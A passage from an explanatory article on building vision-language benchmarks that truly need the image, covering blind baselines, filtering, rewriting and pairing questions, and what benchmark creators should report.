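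As with MMStar, the low accuracy on VAD-R is partly a result of this selection, because the final test used the same kind of classifier and the same model's activations as the selection did. A different model might still find clues in the wording. Eight open models declined only 11.4% of the dataset's unanswerable questions when they had to answer directly, but recognized 78.0% when the prompt asked whether the image was sufficient. Offering "unanswerable" as an option can therefore make a model look far more careful than it would be in ordinary use.

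### Removing, rewriting or pairing

Removing questions is easy to automate, even for hundreds of thousands of them. But it shrinks the benchmark, changes the mix of questions, and can make the exceptions predictable.

Rewriting a question can make the image necessary while keeping the same subject. The MMStar paper suggests replacing "What is the capital of Nebraska?" with a question about the capital of the highlighted area in the image. The answer is still Lincoln, but the model has to recognize the state on the map. Pairing the original question with a second image would not fix it, because the answer would be the same for any image.

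In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) present PoVisLE, a benchmark of 2,366 questions about Polish language and culture. While building it, they gave models the questions without the images, then reworded or removed the ones the models could answer. They also gave 11 models the image and the options without the question. If the models picked the right option more than about 60% of the time, the researchers reviewed the question and could make the wrong options more plausible, add more wrong options, or ask for an answer without options. Nearly 30% of the images came from the annotators' own collections, so models were less likely to have seen them in training.

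Rewriting questions takes much more work, since people have to write each new version and check it again. It can also introduce new cues. For instance, if "none of the above" appears mostly where the original options were weak, a model could learn how often that option is correct.

Removing the answer options prevents models from using them as clues, but it also makes the task harder in other ways. In *DatBench*, average accuracy on AI2D with the image fell from 77.56% to 40.53% when models had to write their own answers. *DatBench* kept the options for questions that need them to show what kind of answer is expected.

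VQA v2 pairs a question with two similar images that have different answers. This keeps the natural question and its usual answer, so the benchmark isn't left with only unusual answers. But a second image with a different answer is hardest to find for questions whose answers are easiest to guess without the image. For example, nearly all dishwashers are the same height, so a benchmark about size would do better to ask about ceiling lights, whose sizes vary more.

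### What benchmark creators should report

A single blind score leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge these problems. For a benchmark that claims to test vision, its creators should report:

- The blind score, sighted score and vision gain of each model, with the same questions and options in both runs, and any difference in the prompts.
- The scores for random guessing and for always giving the most common answer to each type of question.
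- The models and the exact rule they used for filtering, the date, and how many questions of each type the filter removed.
- Blind scores on the finished benchmark from models that took no part in the filtering.
- The gain from a stress test on the finished benchmark, with all questions about the same image or scene in the same part.
- For multiple-choice questions, the scores with the question hidden and with the options in a different order.
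- For paired questions, the pair accuracy and the share of questions that have no partner.

Creators who prune a benchmark should also compare the result with a version from which they removed the same number of questions of each type at random. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the image improves accuracy more because the remaining questions are better or because the mix of question types changed.
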